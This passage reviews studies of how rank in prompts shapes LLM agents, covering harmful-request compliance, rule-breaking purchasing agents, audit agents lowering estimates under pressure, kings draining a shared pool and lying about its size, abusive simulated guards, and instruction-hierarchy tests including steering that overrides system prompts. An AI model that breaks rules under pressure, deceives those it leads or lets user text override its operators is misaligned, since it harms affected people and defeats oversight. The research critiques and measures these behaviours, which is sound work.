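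The harm involved also differs. The researchers give "Tell me a dirty joke" as an example of a prompt, and telling the boss a dirty joke is far less harmful than electrocuting a stranger. If mild requests like this account for most of the gap, rank made the models slightly less prudish, but the result is much more worrying if the gap is just as wide for dangerous requests. Separate figures for mild and serious prompts would show whether it is.

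This comparison again lacks a peer condition, so the gap between bosses and subordinates may arise because models in the boss role refuse more readily, which isn't what people usually mean by obedience.

The numbers in the table are also less reliable than they look, because the study reports different ones elsewhere. There, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B when the boss asks is 6.9% instead of 7.9%, which roughly halves the gap, to 1.1 points. Qwen's figures are 5.5% and 7.3% instead of 8.1% and 11.5%, which reduces its gap to 1.8 points. The judge also adds error. Human raters disagreed with it in about one conversation in six, which is more than the share of conversations it marked as compliant.

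The results over time are also odd. GPT-5's compliance with bosses fell from 7.6% at turn 5 to 7.1% at turn 15. A measure covering the whole conversation should stay level or rise, because an agent that has told the joke by turn 5 has still told it by turn 15. Either the judge assessed each stretch separately or it sometimes gave the same reply different verdicts. The gap barely changed over these turns in any of the three models for which the researchers give the main results.

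### A purchasing agent with a rule to follow

Improper requests in most workplaces are more ordinary than an order to give electric shocks. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) made 12 models the purchasing assistant of a simulated company and asked them to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. In the system prompt, they told the models to be careful with money and mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The best supplier without an environmental certificate charged $2,800 and delivered in two days. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, took seven days and offered lower quality.

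The researchers combined three wordings of the rule with four levels of fine, including none. Across these 12 combinations, each model chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. The researchers call this compliance, but one wording said that certified suppliers were not mandatory, so choosing a cheaper one under that wording broke no rule. When the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models chose one every time, and the other two did so 96% and 83% of the time.

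A small fine made some models less obedient. Gemini 3 Flash's obedience fell from 100% to 34% when the same strict wording came with an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine. Gemini appears to have treated the fine as part of the price of using the cheap supplier. The certified supplier cost $2,400 more, so a guaranteed fine would only have cancelled out the saving, and an unlikely one left the cheap supplier much cheaper on average.

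The researchers then added pressure from inside and outside the company. They used neutral wording, stating that a regulation existed but not that certified suppliers were required. This probably made the models easier to sway.

When a manager authorised the agent to choose any supplier, compliance with the rule fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A large fine limited the drop in the models that had followed the rule most reliably. A board policy that put cost first reduced compliance more than the manager's authorisation did, leaving five models at 0 to 4% whatever the fine.

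**A peer's example.** The peer here was another company, not a colleague of equal rank. When the fine was small, news that the other company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. News that the other company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant only for Nemotron (41 points) and Grok (28 points).

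The researchers tried nine kinds of pressure from an employee, including appeals to the budget, claims of authority and a deadline. With the small fine, no model followed the rule more than 9% of the time when the employee cited a deadline. Some models had rarely followed it even without the deadline, such as Grok, which was already at 8%. But gpt-oss-120B, which had followed the rule at least 84% of the time under this wording, fell to 9%. It still followed the rule 67% of the time when the employee simply claimed the right to decide. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked helped most models, but only one recovered fully from the effect of the deadline.

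So an employee who cited a deadline had more influence than one who claimed authority. This fits Reicher and Haslam's point that Milgram's volunteers responded to the needs of the experiment but not to a bare order. But the deadline was also a better argument. The certified suppliers took at least a week to deliver, so an agent told that the toner was urgent could not satisfy both the employee and the regulation.

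In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation but still recommended an uncertified supplier, so a manager who read its explanation could have caught the problem.

### Do models obey the boss or the argument?

The purchasing experiment can't fully separate the effect of the sender's rank from the effect of the message. The board has more authority than a manager, but it also had a policy telling the agent to save money, while the manager only allowed the agent to do so. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to send the same message from people of different ranks.

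In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) tested nine current models. Each model worked for a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated a figure in a client's accounts, such as how much to set aside for customers who might not pay. The documents supported only half of the client's explanation for its low figure, so there was one best estimate. After the model gave its estimate, the partner in charge of the audit, another senior associate or the client's finance chief wrote to say that it was too high or too low. They asked the model to reconsider but offered no evidence.

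Requests for a lower figure were more dangerous, because a lower figure would make the client's profits look better than the evidence justified. The table shows how often the models complied with these requests. They never lowered the figure in the control condition, where a message only asked them to confirm or revise it.

| Model | Partner asks | Peer asks | Client asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 10.5% | 0% |
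| Qwen3.8 27B | 89.6% | 35.4% | 2.1% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 18.8% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Six GPT-6 and Claude models | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0% |

Rank alone had a large effect in Gemma and Qwen, with gaps of 90 and 54 points between the partner and the peer. Both models lowered the figure even when the request gave no reason. The GPT-6 and Claude models almost never lowered it for anyone. They more often accepted requests for a higher, more cautious figure, doing so in 25% of trials with the partner and 19% with the peer, compared with 4% in the control condition. Granite's results are weak evidence either way because they come from only 16 trials for each request.

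Obeying the partner isn't always wrong, because partners are supposed to review the work and their comments are legitimate under auditing standards. But the standards require evidence, not just a partner's comment, before an estimate changes.

Small changes to the message also made Qwen much less obedient. It obeyed the partner in about 91% of trials overall, but in only 42% when the message ended with an irrelevant remark about the time and place of a team meeting. When the message ended instead with a hint that the associate might be promoted, Qwen obeyed in 1%. The three GPT-6 models responded to the same hint by referring the matter to someone more senior in 72% of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never did. Milgram-style simulations can't detect this third response because they let a model only press the button or refuse.

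Wang describes earlier experiments in which a partner's improper instruction changed human auditors' judgement, but a peer's advice had no significant effect. Gemma and Qwen come closer to this pattern than the GPT-6 and Claude models do, and an audit firm should be more reluctant to use them for that reason. The comparison is rough, because the human auditors were explicitly instructed to do something inappropriate, while the models were only told that someone disagreed.

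## What do models do when a role gives them power over others?

The audit partner in Wang's experiment could ask for a lower figure, but the model could refuse. A simulation that gives an agent real control over the outcome can show how it acts when nobody can stop it.

### How people behave as bosses and kings

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, gave groups of four undergraduates a shared pool of $120, from which each could normally take up to $30. Every $3 taken was worth only $1 to the person who took it, and the four shared whatever stayed in the pool equally. A player's earnings were

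earnings = z/3 + (120 − Z)/4

where z is what that player took and Z is what all four took. Taking one more dollar therefore gained a player about 33 cents and cost 25 cents of the player's own share, a profit of 8 cents. The other three lost 25 cents each. A group that took nothing earned $120 in total, and a group that emptied the pool earned $40.

The equal and king versions worked like those Borah later gave to language models. The king chose last and could take everything left in the pool. In the boss version, the boss also chose last, after three "workers", but could take no more than $30. Each group played once, anonymously and for money.

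Groups of equals earned well above the $40 minimum. Adding a boss made no significant difference (p = 0.71), though with only eight groups under a boss and nine groups of equals, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Having a king significantly reduced the group's earnings. The peasants, who knew what the king could do, left an average of $13.41 of the $30 that each could have taken, which was less than equals left. The kings then took about $48 of the $70 remaining in the pool, and the group earned about $55.

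Cox and colleagues write that kings took $18.16, but they plot each decision as $30 minus the amount taken. The $18.16 is therefore what the kings took beyond the first $30, for a total of about $48.

People's use of power also depended on whose money it was. In a matching set of games, each player started with $10 of their own, and every dollar they put into a group fund tripled. The possible earnings were the same as in the pool games, but the average king took only $0.63 from the fund. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. A peasant who contributes to an empty fund has been generous to the king, while a peasant who takes from a full pool has been a little ungenerous, even if both leave the king the same amount.

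### The same game with a future

Borah kept these payoffs but had agents play up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles before the next round, up to $120, but if they leave less than $12, the pool collapses permanently. The four agents can therefore take $60 a round from a full pool indefinitely.

Suppose that the three peasants take $15 each, which leaves $75. The table compares two choices that the king could make.

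| King takes | Left in pool | Next round's pool | King earns | Each peasant earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $60 | $120 | 15/3 + 60/4 = $20 | $20 |
| $75 | $0 | $0 | 75/3 + 0/4 = $25 | $5 |

A king who takes everything gains $5, while the peasants lose $45 between them. The king also gives up $20 in each of 11 more rounds, or $220. Even a completely selfish king should therefore wait until the last round to take everything, as long as the peasants keep taking $15.

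In each run, one model played all four parts. The next table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds. The last column gives results for a version in which the king announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and may lie about it.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
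| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 models always kept the pool going as equals, but only two always did so under a king. Across all models, the pool survived in 52 of 55 runs among equals, 36 with a boss, 15 with a king and 7 with a king who could lie.

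GPT-5's results suggest that the cap on the boss mattered more than the boss's restraint. The boss took about $30 in every round, the most allowed, and the workers took about $9 each, for a total of $57, just under the sustainable limit. Without the cap, the pool lasted an average of 3.8 rounds.

Borah found that the larger the share of the remaining pool a leader took, the sooner the pool collapsed (a correlation of −0.86), and concluded that the most powerful agent largely determines the group's fate. Some of this correlation follows from the rules, because a king who takes everything ends the game immediately. The peasants were sometimes partly responsible too. In o4-mini's first round they took $27 each, which left $39, so the pool would have shrunk even if the king had taken nothing. Running the game with a GPT-4o king and GPT-5 peasants, and then with the models swapped, would show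 whether the king or the peasants were responsible for GPT-5's collapses.

### Why did the kings take so much?

The models playing kings could mostly do the arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered all 50 questions about sustainable amounts, yet as king it took nearly everything in the first round. When asked to choose between a better long-term strategy and a short-term gain, all six models that Borah tested this way also chose the long-term strategy at least 92% of the time.

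The prompt may partly explain this behaviour. It gave each agent a formula for "Your Payoff This Month" and the number of months left, but no instruction to maximise its total over the year. A model that took the monthly payoff as its goal would empty the pool as soon as it could. Some of GPT-4o-mini's reasoning fits this explanation. As a king, for example, it decided to take $72 of the remaining $78 "to maximise my payoff". Adding a sentence about the yearly total would be an easy way to test this.

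Loaded words like "king" might also explain these results, but Borah found no sign that they mattered. With the king renamed "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A", GPT-4o still survived all five runs, and its leader took 30.0% of the remaining pool per round instead of 29.7%. GPT-4o-mini still collapsed in all five, and its leader took 98.3% instead of 96.1%. Unlike the labels in Barkett's film-review experiment, these seem to have added little to the power the rules already gave the leader. But Borah tested only the most cooperative model and one of the least cooperative, so each had little room to change in one direction. A model such as o3, which survived some runs and not others, might be more sensitive to the wording.

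In the six models Borah analysed, kings announced a false figure for the pool in 108 of 115 rounds (94%). Most understated it, which encourages peasants to leave more for the king. GPT-4o-mini overstated it, which makes little sense if the king wants a bigger share. However, Borah told kings in the prompt that the announcement did not have to match the true value and asked them to explain their "strategy". That comes close to suggesting a lie, so the 94% is weak evidence of how often a model would deceive its subordinates unprompted.

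Lying also did less damage than the survival figures suggest. In the same six models, it shortened the pool's life by an average of 0.7 rounds, which was not statistically significant. It more reliably increased the king's average share of the remaining pool, from 56% to 65%. Lying had a much larger effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash, which wasn't in this analysis. Its pool had survived every run, but with lying it collapsed after three rounds each time.

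Five runs per condition is a small sample, and some of the runs add little information. Borah set the models' randomness to zero in the main experiments, so Gemini's five runs under an honest king produced the same payoffs and the same share for the king. Those runs are closer to one observation than to five. When Borah raised the randomness, GPT-4o survived four of five runs rather than all five, and GPT-4o-mini still collapsed. Newer versions of most of these models have since come out, and they might behave differently as kings.

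### Did people's cooperation fall by as much?

Human kings took about $48 in the first round. Borah treats $18.16 as everything they took, and so calls GPT-4o, whose king took $17.40, the closest model to people. Borah also describes the $13.41 that each human peasant left as the whole pool facing the king. That can't be right, since several simulated kings took more than their peasants had supposedly left. The table below corrects both mistakes. It uses first-round averages and reads Borah's peasant figures as the amount each peasant left out of $30.

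| Players | Each peasant took | Left for the king | King took | King's share | Group earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $17 | $70 | $48 | 69% | $55 |
| GPT-4o | $12 | $84 | $17 | 21% | $84 |
| o3 | $20 | $61 | $13 | 21% | $72 |
| GPT-5 | $16 | $73 | $26 | 35% | $72 |
| o4-mini | $27 | $39 | $29 | 74% | $47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $15 | $75 | $60 | 80% | $50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $15 | $76 | $73 | 96% | $42 |

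On these figures, Llama's king was the closest to human kings in dollars, and GPT-4o's was among the furthest from them. Human kings were greedy but usually left something.

Even this comparison makes the restrained models look better than they should. The human game had only one round, so a king had no future income to protect. Only the last round of the simulation has the same incentives. GPT-4o's king took about $15 a round until round 11, then about $75 in round 12, after reasoning that there was "no need to consider sustainability". In that last round, it was greedier than people were in the human game.

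A king harmed cooperation in both experiments, but whether the harm was similar in size depends on the model. The human groups earned about $55, which is in the middle of the models' range. The survival rates have no human equivalent, because people never saw a depleted pool the next day. The results for bosses match less well. A boss had no detectable effect on what people earned from the pool, but five of the 11 models lost at least three of their five runs with a boss.

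*Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024) comes closer to Borah's design because people play repeatedly. Unequal power still made groups less efficient, especially when players took from a common pool, so experience alone didn't solve the problem. These efficiency results can't be converted into the number of rounds a pool would survive.

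Borah left out the games in which players contribute their own money because standard theories predict the same behaviour with or without those contributions. But the theories were wrong about human kings, which is a good reason to include those games. If a model took $48 from the pool but almost nothing from the fund of players' contributions, it would match people's reluctance to take what others have contributed. We couldn't learn this from a single game, even if the model matched the human average in it.

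### Guards and prisoners

In 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had students play guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. He ended the experiment early because the guards were abusing the prisoners. People usually conclude from it that the role of guard can make ordinary people cruel.

In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) built a small version of the Stanford prison experiment with one guard and one prisoner. The guard spoke first and last, sending ten messages to the prisoner's nine. The guard always aimed to maintain order and control, while the prisoner wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. Some prompts made the guard abusive or respectful and the prisoner rebellious or peaceful, and others left their personalities unspecified. The researchers also varied whether the prompt warned of toxic language and whether it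 mentioned that the Stanford experiment inspired the study. They ran 2,000 conversations with five open models that are now long obsolete.

Mistral failed to keep to its assigned roles in 90.5% of its conversations, and Mixtral in 72.75%. In some, the prisoner started speaking as the guard. The researchers dropped both models and analysed Llama 3, Command R and Orca 2.

Guards played by these three models sometimes gave in. Prisoners got their extra hour in 65% of conversations with Llama 3, 50.5% with Command R and 23% with Orca 2. Prisoners whose goal was to escape succeeded in 3 to 7% of conversations, and most of those played by Llama 3 and Command R never tried to persuade the guard. Prisoners who succeeded usually did so within their first three messages.

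The researchers measured abuse with automatic classifiers that scored messages for toxicity, harassment and violence. The guard's personality influenced these scores most, and the prisoner's goal hardly affected them. Abuse also appeared when the prompt gave no personalities, which is the more interesting result because a guard prompted to be abusive is only following the prompt.

Campedelli and colleagues attribute this to the roles alone, but the conversations also had a prison setting and a guard with orders to keep control. Some included a warning about abusive language or a reference to Stanford, and Bose's results show how much naming a famous experiment can change a model's behaviour. The cleanest test would use only conversations without personalities, warnings or references. There seem to be about 20 of these per model. The test would also need a peer condition, such as two prisoners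 arguing over the same hour in the yard, to separate the effect of the guard's rank from the effect of a hostile setting.

The researchers say that they weren't trying to reproduce human behaviour, which is just as well, because the Stanford experiment is a poor benchmark. Its critics have raised several problems:

- The guards had instructions. Thibault Le Texier, who searched the experiment's archives, reported in 2019 that the organisers had told the guards how to treat the prisoners. The guards also didn't know that they were subjects of the study.
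- Zimbardo ran the prison as its superintendent, so the person studying the abuse was also the guards' boss. Some of their behaviour may have been obedience.
- The volunteers may have been unusual. In 2007, Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland found that an advertisement for a study of "prison life" attracted more aggressive and authoritarian people than one without those words.
- The experiment had no comparison group, and other guards have behaved differently. In a later prison study that Reicher and Haslam ran with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their power and the prisoners overthrew them.

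A simulated guard who turns cruel therefore matches a famous story more clearly than a finding about people. If anything, the first criticism makes the simulation with an abusive guard the more faithful copy, because the simulated and original guards had both been told to be harsh.

### Ranks that nobody assigned

Experimenters assign the roles of king and guard, but in most groups some people gain influence without being appointed. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, looked for this in a simulated village of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Two families had six members each, and the other six agents had no relatives. No agent had a title, and the rules included no votes or punishments.

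In each of 30 rounds, the agents formed communities based on how socially close they were, then discussed who should produce which of three goods. Any agent could make a proposal. Each agent then decided for itself how to divide its labour, and the community pooled and shared out what its members produced. Ji and colleagues measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals.

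Agents who made more proposals had more authority. The link was strong whether all agents had similar skills (regression coefficient 0.82) or each group specialised in a different good (0.78). How much an agent communicated, how wealthy it had become and how strongly it identified with others had no reliable independent effect. Ji and colleagues conclude that authority came more from controlling the agenda than from talking a lot or being rich.

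Some of this may be arithmetic. If others adopt one proposal in five regardless of who makes it, an agent that makes 20 proposals will have four adopted and an agent that makes five will have one. Both are equally persuasive, but the first looks like a leader if authority is measured by the number of proposals adopted. Causation could also run the other way, with agents making more proposals because their earlier ones were adopted. Giving every agent the same number of proposals per round would deal with both problems.

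The agents started with some social structure, because the researchers had assigned the families. When skills were similar, only 6.9% of proposals went from one family to the other, compared with about 24% if agents had picked their audience at random from the whole village. An agent's influence was therefore largely limited to its own family and the unattached agents around it.

Unlike the king, who could take the whole pool without persuading anyone, the most influential villager could not make anyone work and would have lost all its authority as soon as the others stopped adopting its proposals.

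## Why does a rank written in a prompt change behaviour?

In most of these experiments, a few words in the prompt are all that separates a simulated boss from a simulated subordinate. Four explanations could account for the effect of those words, and they make different predictions:

- Imitation: A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Managers and employees write differently in that text, so the word "manager" makes manager-like sentences more likely. If so, a model should show the human patterns straight after pretraining, even when the prompt only implies a rank.
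- Instruction: Developers go on to train models to do as they are told, and "you are the junior trainee" may work as an order to follow the senior. The effect should then be large when the prompt says whose view counts and small when it gives only a job title. It should also appear in decisions more than in pronouns.
- Recall: The training text includes psychology papers and textbooks, so a model may reproduce a published result. Effects should be strongest in set-ups that resemble a well-known experiment.
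- Assistant training: Developers also train models to write like a polite, helpful assistant, and this manner may leak into every role. Bosses and subordinates should then sound and act more alike than they do among people.

More than one of these explanations can be true. Imitation might create a gap between ranks while assistant training narrows it. So far, imitation best explains the pronoun results, and stating an order of precedence has a large effect on who gives way. Recall seems to matter mostly when a prompt names or closely copies a famous study, as in Bose's conformity experiments. The case for imitation rests mostly on ruling out other explanations, because no research on rank has included the obvious test of giving ranks to a model that has had only pretraining.

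### Bigger models and later training

Vijjini and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The table gives the boss's figure minus the subordinate's, in percentage points. For compliance, this is how much more often a model carried out a harmful request from the boss than from the subordinate.

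| Model | Use of "I" | Persuasion | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.06 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.09 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.01 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.09 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 24B | −0.12 | 3.3 | −0.2 |

In every family, the larger model had smaller gaps in persuasion and compliance, but the gap in the use of "I" hardly changed. A simple imitation account doesn't explain this well. Larger models are generally better at predicting text, so their gaps in the use of "I" should have been closer to the human gap of 1.3 points.

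Part of the fall in persuasion has little to do with rank, because the larger models were harder for anyone to persuade. This can't explain the whole fall in Llama, because bosses would have kept their relative advantage if it had become proportionally harder for everyone to persuade. They went from being 30% more successful than subordinates to 9% more successful. In Mistral the advantage barely changed, from 17% to 15%.

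Llama's fall is less certain than the other two, because the study reports inconsistent figures for the larger model. The researchers also ran the larger Llama in a compressed form, so the two Llama models differed in more than size.

Vijjini and colleagues also compared two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy example answers. Preference tuning, which usually comes afterwards, teaches it to give the answers that raters prefer. With preference tuning, the persuasion gap rose from 3.4 to 3.8 points in Mistral 7B and from 2.7 to 2.9 in OLMo 32B, while the compliance gap fell from 3.6 to 3.4 in Mistral and from 1.4 to 0.6 in OLMo. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the effects of rank on persuasion and compliance come mainly from pretraining and the context of the conversation.

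The results suggest that preference tuning adds little. But both versions of each model had already learned from example answers, so the effects could still have come from that supervised fine-tuning.

A modest effect of preference tuning would have been hard to detect. The preference-tuned Mistral is probably the same model as the Mistral 7B in the size comparison, because their pronoun and coordination figures are identical. Yet its persuasion rates differ by 1.6 and 1.9 points between the two sets of results, which are larger differences than those between the two stages of training.

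Preference tuning might even strengthen a role, based on the pronoun results. Before tuning, OLMo's bosses used "I" slightly more than subordinates and "we" slightly less, the reverse of the human pattern. After tuning, they used "I" less and "we" more, as human bosses do. If assistant training made every role sound alike, it should have had the opposite effect. But OLMo's "I" gap after tuning was only 0.08 percentage points, or about one word in 1,250, and in Mistral the "we" gap shrank from 0.12 points to 0.03.

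An untuned model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so testing one would take a different kind of prompt. A researcher could give it the start of a script, with lines headed "Principal" and "Teacher", and let it write the rest. If its teachers used "I" more than its principals did, that would show that pretraining alone could produce the pattern.

### Telling a model to ignore rank

For each effect, Vijjini and colleagues wrote prompts that defined it and asked agents to show a high degree of it, a low degree or none. The prompt that told agents to show no authority bias was one of these. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful requests.

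| Model | Request about the effect | Subordinate asks boss | Boss asks subordinate | Boss's relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None made | 5.2% | 7.4% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | Show no effect | 0.2% | 0.3% | Too few cases |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None made | 7.0% | 9.0% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Show no effect | 5.3% | 6.8% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None made | 8.1% | 11.5% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Show no effect | 6.0% | 8.2% | 37% |

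GPT-5 almost stopped complying with anyone, just as it had almost stopped being persuaded by anyone. Vijjini and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that it is easier to control than the open models, but the prompt again did more than remove the effect of rank. The definition probably just triggered GPT-5's tendency to refuse.

In the two smaller models, the instruction made agents a little less compliant towards everybody, but bosses kept most of their relative advantage. Persuasion followed the same pattern. The researchers write that the open models stayed within 1–2% of their original rates, but their figures show persuasion falling by about 5 to 7 points. Llama's bosses were 30% more persuasive than its subordinates before the instruction and 31% after it.

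GPT-5's pronouns were harder to control. The gap in "I" shrank from 0.38 points to 0.31 with an instruction to show no pronoun effect, and shrank further, to 0.20, with an instruction to show a strong one. The gap in "we" grew with both instructions, from 0.56 points to 0.69 for no effect and 0.81 for a strong one. Llama's small gaps nearly disappeared with the instruction to show no effect, but they also shrank with the instruction to show a strong one.

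Recall of the finding seems a poor explanation for the pronoun gaps. When the prompt described the finding and asked GPT-5 to display it, the "I" gap narrowed. Some models in Deng and Mihalcea's experiment could also identify the human pattern without producing it. The pronoun gaps don't look like obedience to an instruction either, since GPT-5 couldn't remove them when told to, though most people would probably fail at this too.

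The results for persuasion are harder to interpret. When the prompt asked for a high degree of authority bias, GPT-5's bosses and subordinates persuaded their partners about as often as they did without that request (18.0% and 15.5%, compared with 18.2% and 15.7%). If rank worked as an instruction, a more explicit instruction should have widened the gap between bosses and subordinates. Being more explicit did matter in Barkett's experiment, where a stated order of precedence had a large effect and credentials alone had little.

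The wording may explain the difference. "Your partner's judgement takes precedence" specifies what a model should do when two ratings differ, whereas "show a high degree of authority bias" names a fault without specifying how the model should act. A job title can also change behaviour without either instruction. In Wang's audit experiment, Gemma lowered the figure for a partner in every trial but for a peer in only about one in ten.

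### The chief executive and the system prompt

Language models also have their own formal hierarchy, called the instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's system prompt overrides the user's requests. OpenAI included this order in its published rules for its models in 2024, and several companies train their models to follow it. Without it, a customer could get a shop's chatbot to ignore the refund policy just by telling it to.

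This allows a comparison between a ranking that developers deliberately teach and one that a model could pick up from ordinary text. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 writing tasks with pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "write at least ten sentences" and "write fewer than five". In the formal test, one instruction was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. In the social tests, both were in the user's message, with one credited to, for example, a chief executive and the other to an intern. The table shows how often models followed the favoured instruction, leaving out replies that satisfied neither.

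| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | Journal article over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

All three models followed instructions from the chief executive more reliably than those in the system prompt. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn social hierarchies in pretraining and that these may influence them more than the formal hierarchy they learn later, which would support imitation as an explanation for why rank changes behaviour.

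The researchers swapped the job titles and the order of the instructions, so a model that ignored titles would follow the higher-ranked person about 50% of the time. Only GPT-4o-mini clearly favoured the chief executive. Qwen showed almost no preference, and Claude followed the intern about twice as often as the chief executive, which is hard to reconcile with deference to rank. The evidence that models follow majorities is stronger, since all three favoured the majority over the minority.

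The system prompt may also score low because the user's message comes last and contains the task. A model that gave more weight to the latest message would score well below 50% on the formal test. Putting both instructions in the user's message removes that advantage, which could explain Qwen's rise from 14.4% to 54.0% even if the model does not defer to chief executives.

In a follow-up, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the chief executive test on three open models. Geng and colleagues had tested the same three in the 2025 version of their paper, using a more explicit prompt that labelled the two instructions "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the model which to follow if they conflicted. The next table combines the results for the simple prompts. It counts replies that satisfied neither instruction as failures, so Qwen's score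 for the chief executive is lower than the one given earlier.

| Model | Obeyed system prompt | Obeyed chief executive | Obeyed instruction with stated priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 42.1% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2% | 42.5% | 79.7% |

The stated priority worked best in all three models, especially the largest. This is good evidence that models can treat precedence as an instruction, and it fits Barkett's results. The chief executive's figures are harder to judge without the intern's. If Qwen obeyed the chief executive in 34.2% of replies and the 54.0% from the original study still applied, it would have obeyed the intern in about 29%. That five-point gap would be similar to several in the persuasion experiment and much less impressive than the contrast with the system prompt.

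All these models are now old, and some newer ones respect the formal order. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of conflicting instructions and found that the models followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time. They also measured how often the models followed each instruction when both were in the user's message. Compared with that baseline, moving an instruction into the system prompt made Gemma 4 31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it, and gpt-oss-20b 20 points more likely. It made Qwen 2.5 7B 15 points less likely, and the two Llama models 26 and 29 points less likely.

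Authoritative wording in the system prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's obedience by 27 points but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Putting "You are the employee" in the system prompt may therefore influence one model much more than another. Even if two models had learned the same things about employees, they could play the role differently because their developers trained them differently on system prompts.

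### Looking inside the model

Asking a model why it deferred is a poor way to choose between the explanations. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) found that how often models mentioned authority was only weakly related to how often authority changed their choices. GPT-5.4 mentioned it in 8.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 17.5%, but authority changed their recommendations about equally often (22.4% and 24.8%). The study suggests that tuning changes what models say more than what they choose. If so, assistant training could make a simulated subordinate sound independent even though it still defers to its boss.

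Researchers can instead examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. In probing, they train a simple classifier to predict something from these numbers, such as which of two instructions the model will obey. In steering, they change the numbers while the model runs, usually by adding or removing a pattern called a direction, to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

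*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) probed Llama 3.1 8B with an enlarged set of the conflicts from *Control Illusion*. The probes predicted the winner well and relied on different directions for formal and social conflicts. The directions for chief executives, experts and majorities resembled one another, while the direction for system prompts was nearly unrelated to them.

This might mean that the model processes formal and social rank separately. But only the formal conflicts split the instructions between two messages, so the probes may have detected that difference in layout instead. A fairer test would put a chief executive's instruction in one message and an intern's in another, then check whether the new direction was more like those for formal conflicts or those for social ones.

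Zeng also measured how much each instruction contributed to the first word of the answer. In about a quarter of the formal conflicts, the two instructions pushed the answer in opposite directions, which Zeng treats as a sign that the model had detected the conflict. The model followed the system prompt in only 11% of these cases. In the equivalent conflicts between a majority and a minority, it followed the majority 72% of the time. The model may therefore have detected the formal conflict and still followed the user.

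Zeng then tried to make Llama obey the system prompt by adding to its activations the difference between their averages in majority conflicts and in system-prompt conflicts. The question was "What is the capital of China?" One message asked for an answer of fewer than five words and the other for more than 30. Stronger steering made the answer shorter, whichever message had asked for a short one. Zeng concludes that the steering made the model follow instructions regardless of role. But it might just have made the answers shorter, and a random change of the same size also shortened them in one of the two arrangements.

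Zeng and colleagues had more success with a different method in the follow-up. They found the parts of the model where the user's instruction had more influence than the system prompt's. There, they multiplied the stored values for the system prompt's instruction by 3.5 and cut those for the user's to a quarter. The three open models then obeyed the system prompt in 74 to 84% of replies to the simple prompts. When the researchers used the method against the chief executive, obedience fell to between 8% and 16%. But they chose which instruction to amplify each time, so they showed how to override a hierarchy but didn't find where the model represents one.

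Even an accurate probe may not reveal what causes a decision. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probe predicted which instruction Llama 3.1 8B would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% from surface features such as the type of instruction. But on a subset of four conflicts, steering the model along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised obedience to the system prompt only from 13.2% to 15.6%. Steering along an average of four other directions raised it to 53.0%.

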